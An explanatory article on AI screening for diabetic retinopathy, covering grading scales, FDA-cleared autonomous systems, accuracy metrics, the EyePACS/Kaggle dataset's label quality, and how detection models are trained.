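# AI screening for diabetic retinopathy: the EyePACS dataset, FDA-cleared autonomous systems and their errors

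## What does a retinal screening system have to decide?

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of blindness among adults of working age. The damage is often visible in a fundus photograph, a colour photograph of the retina taken through the pupil, before the patient notices any change in vision. Health services therefore screen people with diabetes by photographing both eyes and having a trained grader or a doctor look for signs of disease. Software can now examine the photographs instead, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared three product lines to issue a result that no specialist has checked: LumineticsCore (first sold as IDx-DR), EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

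The software reports whether a person's diabetic retinopathy is severe enough to need an eye specialist, and people have to set that threshold beforehand. The FDA trials and the English screening programme use different thresholds, which makes their accuracy figures harder to compare.

### The disease and its lesions

Years of high blood sugar damage the walls of the retina's capillaries, its finest blood vessels. Some capillaries bulge and leak. Others close, leaving the patch of retina they fed short of oxygen. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of diabetic retinopathy*, trace the sight-threatening complications of DR to these changes. Leaking fluid can collect in the macula, the central area of the retina used for reading and recognising faces, and make it swell. This swelling, called diabetic macular oedema (DME), can occur at any stage of DR. Lack of oxygen can trigger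 the growth of new blood vessels, at which point doctors call the disease proliferative. The new vessels are fragile and bleed into the gel that fills the eye. Scar tissue that forms along them can shrink and pull the retina away from the back of the eye.

The earliest sign in a photograph is usually a microaneurysm, a bulge in a capillary wall that looks like a tiny red dot. Haemorrhages are red marks of various sizes. They look like blots where the blood lies deep in the retina and like flames where it has spread among the nerve fibres near the surface. Exudates are yellowish deposits of fat from leaking vessels. Cotton wool spots are pale patches with soft edges. As more capillaries close, the veins look beaded, and small abnormal vessels called intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) appear within the retina. New vessels, on the optic disc or elsewhere, mark the proliferative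 stage.

Many grading decisions depend on small differences. Under the *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* grading definitions (2025), graders compare colour and red-free versions of an image to tell a microaneurysm from a speck of pigment, and they disregard an IRMA that is visible only in the red-free version. An eye with eight blot haemorrhages gets a higher grade than one with seven. Macular swelling is harder still to judge because a single photograph doesn't show depth. Graders infer swelling from exudates near the centre of the macula, or look for it in stereo pairs of photographs. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section, measures retinal thickness directly.

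### Why screen, and who goes unscreened

Screening has to find diabetic retinopathy before symptoms appear, because many patients notice nothing until a bleed or macular oedema threatens their sight, according to *Present and future screening programs for diabetic retinopathy*. A letter chart alone therefore misses too much. Doctors can treat the disease with lasers and with injections that suppress the growth of new vessels, but treatment is better at preserving sight than at restoring it. *Assessment of knowledge, attitude, and practice toward diabetic retinopathy* repeats the common claim that early detection and treatment can cut the risk of severe visual loss by up to 95%. No screening programme should expect to achieve that maximum on average.

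England's national screening programme began in 2003 and by 2017–18 was screening 2.2 million people a year, 82.7% of those invited, according to a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician*. By 2009–10, DR was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England, for the first time in at least five decades. Diabetes care improved over the same years, so the change cannot be attributed to screening alone. In the United States, which has no national programme of this kind, DR is still the leading cause of new blindness in that age group, according to *Increase the proportion of adults with diabetes*, a page from the federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion.

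The number of people to screen keeps growing. The International Diabetes Federation's *Over 250 million people worldwide unaware they have diabetes* (2025) reports that 589 million adults have diabetes, including 252 million who do not know it, and projects 853 million by 2050. Owens, Gurudas and colleagues (2025), in *IDF diabetes Atlas*, pooled 42 photographic studies from 21 countries and found DR in 23% of people with diabetes and sight-threatening DR in 11%. Their 6% figure for proliferative disease is somewhat doubtful, because the figure for 2015–2019 was 1.4% and the newer pool mixes hospital clinics with community surveys.

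An individual's risk of DR depends mainly on how long they have had diabetes. In US figures from *Diabetes and the Retina*, 21% of people who have had diabetes for less than ten years have DR, compared with 76% of those who have had it for more than twenty. The share with proliferative disease rises from about 1% to 32% between the same two groups.

In 2023, 66.0% of Americans with diagnosed diabetes had the yearly eye examination, against a federal target of 70.3%. Among uninsured adults under 65, 35.2% had one, according to ODPHP. Across the US studies in a *BMJ Open* review, a median of 70.1% of people with diabetic retinopathy were unaware they had it, according to ReachMD's *US Diabetic Retinopathy Care Cascade Shows Major Drop-Offs* (2026). Screening in ordinary clinics could reach some of them, but a photograph helps only if the patient then sees a specialist. Reported rates of follow-up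 after such screening range from 30% to 75%, according to *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (2026).

### Three ways to grade the same eye

Researchers use the scale of the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), a large US trial of laser treatment. A grader scores 21 kinds of lesion in each of seven photographic fields, and a computer program turns the scores into one of 14 levels, from 10 (no DR) to 85 (advanced proliferative disease). Yang and colleagues explain that the scale is trusted because, in 3,711 untreated eyes, the level at the start predicted the risk of proliferative disease one, three and five years later. It is too laborious for a busy clinic, so in 2002 an international group condensed it into five grades, now the most common scale in clinical use. England has its own shorter scheme, with an R grade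 for retinopathy and a separate M grade for the macula.

The table lines up the three scales. The match between the international and ETDRS scales comes from Yang and colleagues, and the English equivalents come from Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. The lesion descriptions follow the English definitions and Cleland (2023), *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*.

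| International grade | ETDRS level | English grade | Typical lesions | Disease in the FDA trials? | Referable in England? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apparent DR | 10–15 | R0 | None, or doubtful | No | No |
| Mild | 20 | R1 | Microaneurysms only | No | No |
| Moderate | 35 | R1 | Some haemorrhages, exudates or cotton wool spots | **Yes** | **No** |
| Moderate | 43, 47 | R2 | More haemorrhages, definite IRMA, or beading of a vein in one area | Yes | Yes |
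| Severe | 53 | R2 | More than 20 haemorrhages in all four quadrants, beading in two, or prominent IRMA in one | Yes | Yes |
| Proliferative | 60 and above | R3 (from level 61) | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina | Yes | Yes |
| Macular oedema | Any | M1 | Exudates or thickening near the centre of the macula | Yes | Yes |

Patients with "referable" disease don't all go to the same place. Under the English programme's *Features-based grading outcomes guidance* (2025), patients with active proliferative disease go to hospital urgently, and those with higher-risk R2 go there as routine referrals. Patients with lower-risk R2 first go to a surveillance clinic for more photographs. M1 also covers slightly more than oedema. An exudate within one disc diameter of the centre of the macula qualifies, as does a microaneurysm there if the patient's vision has fallen to 6/12 (20/40) or worse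 with no other explanation.

The two systems differ in the third row of the table. The FDA trials looked for more-than-mild DR (mtmDR). *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) defines this as ETDRS level 35 or higher, or macular oedema, in at least one eye. In England, level 35 with a healthy macula is graded R1M0, and the patient returns for the next routine screening.

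The same software output can be right under one referral standard and wrong under another. Suppose a patient's worse eye has a few haemorrhages and one exudate far from the macula, which puts it at level 35. Flagging this patient counts as a correct detection in an FDA trial but as a false positive under the English referral standard. If the software clears the patient instead, the result is a miss in the trial and correct under the English standard.

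The difference matters because level 35 is where detection is hardest. The system in the IDx-DR trial flagged every participant at level 43 or above, so all its misses were either at level 35 or cases of macular oedema with milder retinopathy. Removing level 35 from the definition of disease will therefore tend to raise measured sensitivity, even if the software is unchanged. This is easy to miss because the official benchmarks are almost alike. The IDx-DR trial had to show sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%, while the English programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% and 80%, but for a different condition.

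The reference standard, the human grading used to score the software, also differs. In the IDx-DR trial, certified graders at an independent laboratory, called a reading centre, graded stereo photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images. The English standard is the screening programme's own final grade, based on its routine photographs.

There is a case for each referral threshold. Abràmoff and colleagues summarise American clinical advice as yearly follow-up for no or mild DR and a specialist's evaluation for anything worse, so referral starts at level 35. The English definitions list a one-year risk of proliferative disease of 6.2% for the band that includes level 35, compared with 11.3% and 20.7% for the next two bands. A programme that reliably calls people back can monitor the lowest-risk of these groups with photographs and keep hospital appointments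 for the other two. The same policy would be riskier where a third of patients miss the yearly examination.

### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. To know how likely their result is to be correct, patients need the predictive values instead. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not.

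Predictive values depend on how common the condition is among the people screened. Suppose IDx-DR screens 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have mtmDR, with the 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity that Abràmoff and colleagues measured. Of the 100 patients with mtmDR, the system finds about 87 and misses 13. Of the 900 without it, the system clears about 816 and wrongly flags 84. Only 87 of the 171 flagged patients have the condition, a positive predictive value of 51%, so about half of those sent to a specialist did not need to go. A negative result is much more reliable, since only 13 of the 829 cleared patients have mtmDR, a negative predictive value of 98.4%.

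The general formula for the positive predictive value is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same software and a prevalence of 5%, the positive predictive value falls to 33%. At 24%, close to the prevalence in the trial, it is 75%. A clinic that screens mostly people with new, well-controlled diabetes will therefore see more false alarms for every true case than the trial did, even if the software performs as it did there.

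Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the operating threshold the developer chooses. The software typically turns each set of photographs into a score and reports disease when the score is above that threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance across all possible thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. It is useful for comparing models in a laboratory, but patients get their results at one threshold, and a model with an excellent AUC can still miss too much disease or raise too many false alarms if that threshold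 is poorly chosen.

The system can't always give a result, because cataracts, small pupils and poor focus can make photographs unreadable. Imageability is the share of people for whom the system obtains usable photographs and gives a result. In the IDx-DR trial it was 96.1% among participants for whom the reading centre had completed a grading. At that rate a clinic has to photograph about 1,041 people to get the 1,000 results in the example, and it still has to deal with the other 41. The trial reported people without a result separately and excluded them from its main sensitivity figure. Rudnicka and colleagues, who tested eight systems on routine English screening photographs, counted an unreadable image as a positive result, because a human would have to look at it. This difference is another reason why sensitivities from different studies may not match.

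### Autonomous use and triage use

An autonomous system gives a result that people use without a clinician reading the images. In the American approach, staff in a primary care clinic take the photographs and the software returns one of two answers. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), IDx-DR reports either that the patient has more than mild DR and should see an eye care professional, or that the patient does not and should come back in 12 months. The primary care clinician acts on that answer, and an eye specialist first sees the retina at the referral visit, if the patient goes.

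In triage, the software clears low-risk cases and passes the rest, including images it cannot read, to human graders, who grade them as usual. In England a senior grader confirms any referral to hospital, so a positive result from the software never sends a patient there by itself. Humans may also check a sample of the cleared cases, which is a random 10% in the English model that *Retinal Physician* describes. Scotland adopted automated triage in 2011, and Singapore uses a partly automated version nationally.

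A false alarm is more serious in autonomous use than in triage. In autonomous use, the 84 false alarms in the worked example would lead to 84 unnecessary specialist appointments, each of which a patient has to travel to and somebody has to pay for. In triage, they would only give graders 84 more sets of photographs to read. A triage service can therefore use a lower threshold and miss fewer cases.

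The difference is much smaller for a missed case, because under either arrangement nobody looks at the photographs of a person the software has cleared, apart from any quality-control sample. The patient waits for the next screening, which should be a year later in the United States. In England it can now be two years later, because since October 2023 the programme has invited people every second year after two clear screens in a row, according to RCOphth's *NHS diabetic eye screening intervals have changed for people at lower risk* (2023).

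## What is the EyePACS dataset, and how reliable are its grades?

EyePACS is an American telemedicine network for diabetic eye screening. Jorge Cuadros and George Bresnick described it in 2009, and it later supplied 88,702 graded photographs for a public competition. Researchers still train and test models on those photographs, so mistakes in the grades affect both what a model learns and how good it appears to be.

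*EyeArt + EyePACS* (Bhaskaranand, Cuadros and colleagues, 2015) describes how the EyePACS network screens patients. Staff at a primary care clinic take eight photographs of each patient, one of the outside of each eye and three of each retina, and send them to a secure server. A certified reader elsewhere grades the photographs and returns a report with a referral recommendation.

The reader marks each DR lesion listed in an online template as absent, present or impossible to grade, rather than picking an overall grade. The answers determine a grade on the five-step international scale, from 0 (no DR) to 4 (proliferative), and a separate yes or no for macular oedema. Bresnick, a former member of the ETDRS group, based the protocol on the ETDRS scale.

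EyePACS can train readers who are not eye doctors because their task is to spot lesions, not to diagnose. Slides by Cuadros, published by the US charity Prevent Blindness (2024), describe a small test with two family doctors and a medical technician. After remote training, each graded about 85 cases, and their results exceeded the British Diabetic Association's screening criteria. The test compared their grades with an expert's reading of the same cases, so it does not show how often experts are right.

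Many of the patients attend safety-net clinics, which treat people with low incomes or no insurance. *Blind spots in telemedicine* reports that 112 such clinics in California had used EyePACS for at least three years by about 2015.

### The public set and the private ones

In February 2015 Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, launched a contest to write software that could grade EyePACS photographs. The California Healthcare Foundation sponsored it. More than 650 teams competed for $100,000 in prizes, according to one team's account, *Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy with deep learning*. Contestants received 35,126 photographs with grades for training and 53,576 without grades for testing. The counts below come from *Combining Fine- and Coarse-Grained Classifiers for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Bajwa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2020).

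| Grade | Training photographs | Share | Test photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no DR | 25,810 | 73.5% | 39,533 | 73.8% |
| 1: mild | 2,443 | 7.0% | 3,762 | 7.0% |
| 2: moderate | 5,292 | 15.1% | 7,861 | 14.7% |
| 3: severe | 873 | 2.5% | 1,214 | 2.3% |
| 4: proliferative | 708 | 2.0% | 1,206 | 2.3% |
| Total | 35,126 | 100% | 53,576 | 100% |

The training set has 36 photographs without DR for every proliferative one. This ratio is roughly what a screening service sees, but it gives a model few examples of proliferative disease, which most urgently needs treatment. The imbalance also makes overall accuracy a poor measure, since a program that graded every test photograph 0 (no DR) would be right 73.8% of the time.

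The labels also limit what a model can learn. The English referral threshold falls inside grade 2, so a model trained only on these grades can't learn it. EyePACS readers record macular oedema, but the Kaggle release has only the retinopathy grade. The target in the FDA trials, more-than-mild DR, includes macular oedema, so a model trained on the Kaggle release can't learn the whole target.

Companies have obtained much larger collections from EyePACS. Eyenuk tested an early version of its EyeArt system on 434,023 photographs from 54,324 patient visits between 2006 and 2013. A later study, *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, used 850,908 photographs from 107,001 visits to 404 clinics. Google researchers led by Varun Gulshan trained a well-known 2016 model largely on EyePACS images, and the company later assembled a training set of more than 1.6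 million photographs from 238,610 people, most of them from EyePACS. "Tested on EyePACS" can refer to any of these collections, and scores from different ones are not directly comparable.

### The competition's score

Kaggle ranked the entries by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between two graders that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. The formula is

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (N − 1)²

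Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of photographs that the clinician graded i and the software graded j. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if the two had graded independently, each using every grade as often as they actually did. N is the number of grades, five. The weight w is the penalty for disagreement, which is 1/16 for a difference of one grade and 1 for a difference of four. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

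Suppose a clinician grades ten eyes, seven as 0, two as 2 and one as 4 (proliferative). Two programs each match the clinician on every eye except the proliferative one, which program A grades 3 and program B grades 0. The factor of 1/16 cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

Program B's observed penalty is 4² = 16. To get its expected penalty, pair the clinician's grades with B's grades (eight 0s and two 2s) at random:

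(7 × 2 ÷ 10) × 2² + (2 × 8 ÷ 10) × 2² + (1 × 8 ÷ 10) × 4² + (1 × 2 ÷ 10) × 2² = 25.6

Its kappa is 1 − 16 ÷ 25.6 = 0.375. Program A has an observed penalty of 1 and an expected penalty of 29.8, so its kappa is 0.97. Both programs are 90% accurate. A third program that graded every eye 0 would be 70% accurate and have a kappa of 0.

Ben Graham, a statistician at the University of Warwick, won with a kappa of 0.84958. In his *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection competition report* (2015), he explains how the squared penalty affected his answers. His software gave each eye a number between 0 and 4, which he had to round to a whole grade. If an eye was probably a 0 but might be a 1 or a 2, answering 1 could score better because it avoided the risk of a fourfold penalty for being two grades off. He therefore tuned the cut-offs to the score, settling on 0.57, 1.37, 2.30 and 3.12. A clinic would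 instead have to set its cut-offs by weighing missed disease against unnecessary referrals.

### One clinician and one photograph

A single clinician graded each Kaggle photograph from the image alone, according to *DRStageNet* (Men, Fhima and colleagues, 2023). Graham's software had to match that grade. Because there was no second reading, nobody can tell from the data which grades were doubtful.

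Some of the photographs are barely readable. Kaggle warned contestants that images might contain artefacts or be out of focus, too dark or too bright. For *Replication study* (Voets, Møllersen and Bongo, 2018), one author, who was not an ophthalmologist, checked the quality of every image using published grading instructions. He rejected about 19.9% of them, leaving 71,056 images, according to *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach for the Detection of referable Diabetic Retinopathy* (2021). An earlier estimate put the unreadable share at 25%.

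In *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019) had two experts make a more detailed assessment, sorting Kaggle photographs into "Good", "Usable" and "Reject". The resulting EyeQ dataset has labels for the 28,792 photographs that remained after the experts dropped those they found ambiguous. The experts rejected 5,540 of these (19%), and the Kaggle data has a DR grade for each of them.

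According to Fu and colleagues' counts, the experts rejected 54% of the photographs with grade 4, compared with 18% of those with grade 0 and 22% of those with grade 2. This is likely because proliferative disease causes bleeding into the gel of the eye, which clouds the view. Removing poor images may therefore discard about half of the most serious cases, but keeping them means training on some photographs in which the disease is hard to see.

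The rejected images are still somewhat useful. The EyeQ standard requires a view good enough to diagnose other eye diseases too, so some rejected images show DR lesions clearly. When Fu and colleagues trained three networks on the whole Kaggle training set, the best was 91.7% accurate on Good images and 90.2% accurate on rejected ones. Voets and colleagues found that leaving unreadable photographs out of training did not improve their model.

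EyePACS photographs come without OCT scans, so researchers who want to label macular oedema have to rely on exudates near the centre of the macula. This method cannot identify a swollen macula that has no exudates. The distance researchers allow is also partly a matter of convention. Google's researchers counted exudates within two disc diameters of the centre in the images they used to tune one model, but within one disc diameter in the images they used to test it.

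### How often graders disagree

That Google study, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), is the most informative test of how well people grade EyePACS photographs. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently. They then discussed each photograph they disagreed on until all three agreed, a process called adjudication. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs separately.

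The researchers compared everyone's grades with the agreed grades for the 1,813 fully gradable photographs. Working alone, the three specialists had found between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse DR. Their majority vote found 88%. Majority voting still missed 25 of the 210 photographs that they finally agreed showed moderate or worse disease, and 22 of those 25 had been graded as having no DR. The other ophthalmologists found 75% to 76% individually and 84% by majority vote. False alarms were rare in both groups, with specificities of 97.5% or higher.

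These figures may overstate the specialists' accuracy, because the specialists had set the agreed grades themselves. But the low sensitivity does not seem limited to these six doctors. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, human graders in Thailand's national screening programme found 74% of referable DR when compared with an international panel of retina specialists who adjudicated 25,326 images.

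A retina specialist then examined all 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated one:

- In 69 of them (36%) the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms.
- In 39 (20%) the dispute was over whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens.
- In 30 (16%) it was over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

The last kind matters when the eye has no other lesions, because it then decides between mild and moderate DR, and so whether an American patient gets a referral. The specialists also found that the written definitions didn't settle every case. For example, they had to agree among themselves when numerous haemorrhages in a single photograph of the macula should count as severe. They reported being more precise during adjudication than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

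Kappa penalizes a grade that is too high as much as one that is too low, so it can't distinguish a cautious screening tool from one that misses a quarter of the patients it should refer. In this study, the Google model and one of the ophthalmologists both scored 0.84 against the adjudicated grades. The ophthalmologist missed more disease, finding 75.2% of moderate or worse DR with a specificity of 99.1%. The model found 97.1% but gave more false positives, with a specificity of 92.3%.

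Because adjudicating a whole training set would be too expensive, Krause and colleagues adjudicated only 3,737 photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training images, and used them to choose the model's settings. The AUC for moderate or worse DR rose from 0.942 with Google's earlier model to 0.986. But they had also enlarged the input images and the training set, and larger images alone raised the AUC to 0.960, so the contribution of adjudication is unclear. Adjudication is more clearly useful for testing. The model with larger images had an AUC of 0.978 when scored against the specialists' majority vote but 0.960 against the adjudicated grades, so the weaker reference standard had overstated its performance.

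### Checking the labels

Faulty labels can also make software look worse than it is. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) studied 736,083 photographs from Lifeline Express, a national screening programme in China. Graders with English NHS certificates had labelled each image as referable or not, using the English threshold of R2. Measured against their labels, a deep learning system had a sensitivity of 79.6%, far below the 92.5% its developers had reported from the laboratory.

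The system had cleared 9,339 images that the graders called referable and flagged 57,886 that they called non-referable. Ophthalmologists who knew neither the system's result nor the original grade re-examined a sample of both groups. They overturned 560 of 880 referable labels (64%) and 140 of 2,710 non-referable ones (5%). If the same rates held for all the disputed images, about 8,900 labels were wrong, or 1.2% of the dataset. Correcting for them raised the estimated sensitivity to 92.1% and the specificity slightly, from 91.6% to 92.1%.

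A small error rate could have this large an effect because referable disease was rare. The graders had called 45,740 images referable, and about 5,900 of those labels, or 13%, were probably wrong. Each one counted as a case the software had missed. Where the ophthalmologists found no DR at all, the most common cause of the error was severe short-sightedness, which changes how the retina looks. When graders missed referable disease, they had most often overlooked scars from earlier laser treatment.

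The ophthalmologists re-examined images on which the software and the graders disagreed, so every label they changed improved the software's score. Wang and colleagues also checked a smaller sample of images on which the two agreed, and found errors in 2.5% of 200 positives and 0.1% of 1,000 negatives. Applying those rates to the full dataset would lower the corrected sensitivity from 92.1% to about 90.5%. But 0.1% of 1,000 is a single photograph, so the number of cases that both the graders and the software missed is very uncertain. The main finding probably holds, since most of the apparent shortfall came from the labels, but 92.1% is best read as an optimistic estimate.

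Checks on public datasets, including the Kaggle set, have the same limitation. Men and colleagues trained a model on several of these datasets and selected 247 photographs where its grade differed from the label by at least three grades. Two retina specialists, who did not know the label or the dataset, judged that 147 of the labels (59%) were wrong. They also found another eye disease in 106 photographs and considered 24 unreadable. These were the most extreme disagreements among tens of thousands of images, so 59% is not an estimate of how many EyePACS labels are wrong.

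The same group later used this check to correct data. In *Multisource domain training with retinal expert-in-the-loop for accurate diabetic retinopathy staging*, Zacharowicz, Men and colleagues (2026) used 91,984 photographs from six public datasets. They trained a model, sent a selection of its apparent errors to one retina specialist who could not see the original labels, corrected the data and retrained the model. The first of three rounds focused on errors of two grades or more, and the later two on errors of about one grade. The specialist reviewed 3,984 photographs and changed the labels of 2,592, or 65% of those reviewed and 2.8% of the whole collection.

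To measure the benefit, the researchers trained on five datasets, tested on the sixth, and repeated this for each dataset. With the new labels and the same model design, average kappa rose from 0.89 to 0.91, and accuracy across the five grades rose by 3.6%. But the new labels are one specialist's opinion, and any mistake that the model shared with the original graders is still in the data. The final model's kappa on EyePACS was 0.89, which can't be fairly compared with Graham's 0.85 because he also had to grade the unreadable photographs.

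### Other public datasets and the meaning of a score

The table compares the six datasets in that study, using descriptions from Men and colleagues. All six now have grades on the international scale. The last column gives the share of photographs with moderate DR or worse after the researchers removed unreadable and unsuitable images.

| Dataset | Photographs | Country | Camera | Grading | Moderate or worse |
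|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle EyePACS | 88,702 | United States | Various | One clinician per image; no DME grade | 19% |
| DDR | 13,673 | China | Various | Graders trained by ophthalmologists; some lesions outlined; no DME grade | 45% |
| APTOS | 5,590, of which 3,662 have public grades | India | Various | A group of doctors; no DME grade | 40% |
| BRSET | 16,266, of which 2,489 are usable images from people with diabetes | Brazil | Nikon and Canon | One grade per image; DME graded | 22% |
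| Messidor-2 | 1,748 | France | Topcon | No official grades; Google released adjudicated ones; DME graded | 26% |
| IDRiD | 516 | India | Kowa | One grade per image; lesions outlined; DME graded | 62% |

EyePACS is by far the largest of the six datasets, and its variety of cameras makes it a harder and more realistic test than a set from a single camera. Among the smaller sets, Messidor-2 has the advantage of grades that three specialists adjudicated, and IDRiD has lesion outlines. Chankhachon, Kansomkeat and colleagues have since reissued those outlines with expert checks in *Refined IDRiD*. IDRiD's photographs come from an eye clinic, where disease is far more common than in screening, so positive predictive values measured on it would be much too high for a primary care practice. None of the six datasets comes from Africa.

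A high score on the Kaggle test set shows that a model can reproduce EyePACS grades on photographs from EyePACS clinics, but its performance elsewhere has to be tested separately. Voets and colleagues tried to replicate Google's 2016 model using the Kaggle photographs. Their version had an AUC of 0.94 on Kaggle images and only 0.80 on Messidor-2, while Google had reported 0.99 on both of its test sets. They could not tell whether the lower scores came from having only one grade per image, using different images, missing details that Google had not published, or making a mistake of their own.

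Single grades are probably not the whole explanation. Men and colleagues also trained models on the Kaggle photographs alone. For moderate or worse DR, these models did about as well on other datasets as their multi-source model, which had an AUC of 0.979 on Messidor-2, so a model can evidently learn something that transfers even from imperfect labels. The two groups used different grades for Messidor-2, though, which may explain part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.979.

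All the models that Men and colleagues compared did worse on a seventh dataset, DRTiD from Shanghai, where the AUC of their main model fell to 0.922. Ophthalmologists had graded those eyes from two photographs, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc. The models received only the macula photograph, so some of the disease was presumably outside the frame. The Kaggle test can't reveal such misses, because its grades cover only what is visible in the one photograph.

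## How is a model trained to detect diabetic retinopathy?

A model learns to detect diabetic retinopathy from photographs that people have already graded. The model grades a photograph, then a training program measures the error and adjusts the model slightly. This repeats many times over the whole collection. Developers also choose how to prepare the photographs, how heavily to penalise each kind of error, and what score counts as disease. Some of these choices affect accuracy as much as the model's design does.

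### Preparing the photograph

A fundus photograph shows the retina as a circle on a black background. The circle's size and position vary from camera to camera, so software usually finds its edge, centres it and scales it to a standard square. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, followed the method of Google's 2016 model and reduced every image to 299 by 299 pixels. That size suited the network they started from, which had been trained on 299-pixel pictures of everyday objects. They doubt that an ophthalmologist could find lesions in an image that small, and Google's later model did better with larger ones.

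The software then rescales the pixel values, which usually run from 0 to 255. The choice of new range can affect the model's performance. Voets and colleagues tried three ways of rescaling in their first attempt, and the AUC on Kaggle photographs ranged from 0.86 with values between 0 and 1 to 0.94 with values between −1 and 1. Google had not published which range it used.

Developers also make altered copies of the training photographs. For the grading model in *ORDER-DR*, Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) flipped images at random, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and varied their brightness, contrast and colour. Each altered image keeps its original grade, so the model has to rely on features that these changes don't remove.

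Many systems check the quality of a photograph before grading it. IDx-DR has detectors for focus, exposure, colour balance and whether the image shows the right part of the retina. The results reach the operator within seconds, so the photograph can be retaken while the patient is still there. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, after three failures the operator widens the pupils with eye drops and tries again. Such a check can be stricter than a human grader. In *Automated Identification of Different Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Malerbi, Nakayama and colleagues (2024) tested software for a handheld camera in Brazil. The software's quality network rejected the photographs of 20 of 327 patients (6.1%), although human experts had been able to grade them.

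### From pixels to a score

Most of these systems use a convolutional neural network, which slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values by the numbers in a filter and adds the results. The sum is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Early layers of filters respond to edges and spots. Later layers work on the output of earlier ones and respond to larger patterns, and the last layer turns these into a score. Training sets all the numbers, so nobody has to program in what a haemorrhage looks like. The network that Gulshan, Peng and colleagues used in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016) had 22 million of these numbers.

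Developers usually take a network that has learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and then train it further on photographs of retinas. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, measured the benefit on a collection of 143,669 photographs with five grades of diabetic retinopathy. A network called ViT-base graded 65.8% of the validation images correctly when it had first been trained on ImageNet and 41.8% when it started from random numbers. For another network, SwinV2-tiny, the figures were 69.6% and 55.6%.

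The same approach can adapt a model to a new camera. Malerbi and colleagues trained one of their networks on EyePACS photographs and then on 17,330 images from the handheld camera. Using a single photograph of each eye, this network and a second one together detected 90.2% of patients with more-than-mild DR, with a specificity of 85.1%. Some of the researchers worked for the camera's manufacturer.

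A large network can memorise its training photographs instead of learning what the disease looks like. To limit this, Gulshan and colleagues set aside 20% of their development images as a tuning set and stopped training when the AUC on those images peaked. They also trained ten networks on the same data and averaged their scores, which cancels out some of the random errors from training.

### Penalising the right errors

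The loss function is the formula that turns the model's errors into a single number for training to reduce. A model that chooses among five grades produces five probabilities that add up to 1, and the usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct grade)

If the model gives the correct grade a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11. If that probability is only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other grades. Suppose an eye has proliferative disease (grade 4) and two models both give that grade a probability of 0.3. One puts the remaining 0.7 on severe DR (grade 3) and the other puts it on no DR (grade 0). Both have a loss of 1.20, although the second error is far more dangerous.

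Some losses therefore add a penalty for distance. One way is to multiply each grade by its probability, add the results to get an expected grade, and penalise its distance from the true grade. The expected grade is 3.3 for the first model and 1.2 for the second, so the second model's penalty is four times as large (2.8 against 0.7).

Developers can also change the target labels used in training. Ordinary label smoothing trains the model to assign, for example, 90% probability to the correct grade and spread the other 10% evenly. In *Non-uniform label smoothing for diabetic retinopathy grading from retinal fundus images*, Galdran, Chelbi and colleagues used a version based on how experts' grades relate to one another, which treats a neighbouring grade as a more acceptable answer than a distant one. Their version raised quadratic weighted kappa from 0.73 with plain cross-entropy to 0.78 without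 lowering AUC, while ordinary smoothing generally made the network perform worse.

Order-aware training doesn't help every network, though. Sheng and colleagues trained several networks on the Indian APTOS photographs and tested them on Messidor-2, from France. An order-aware loss lowered kappa from 0.44 to 0.37 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.49 for another. Using larger images affected the second network more than changing the loss did, raising its kappa with the order-aware loss from 0.49 to 0.57.

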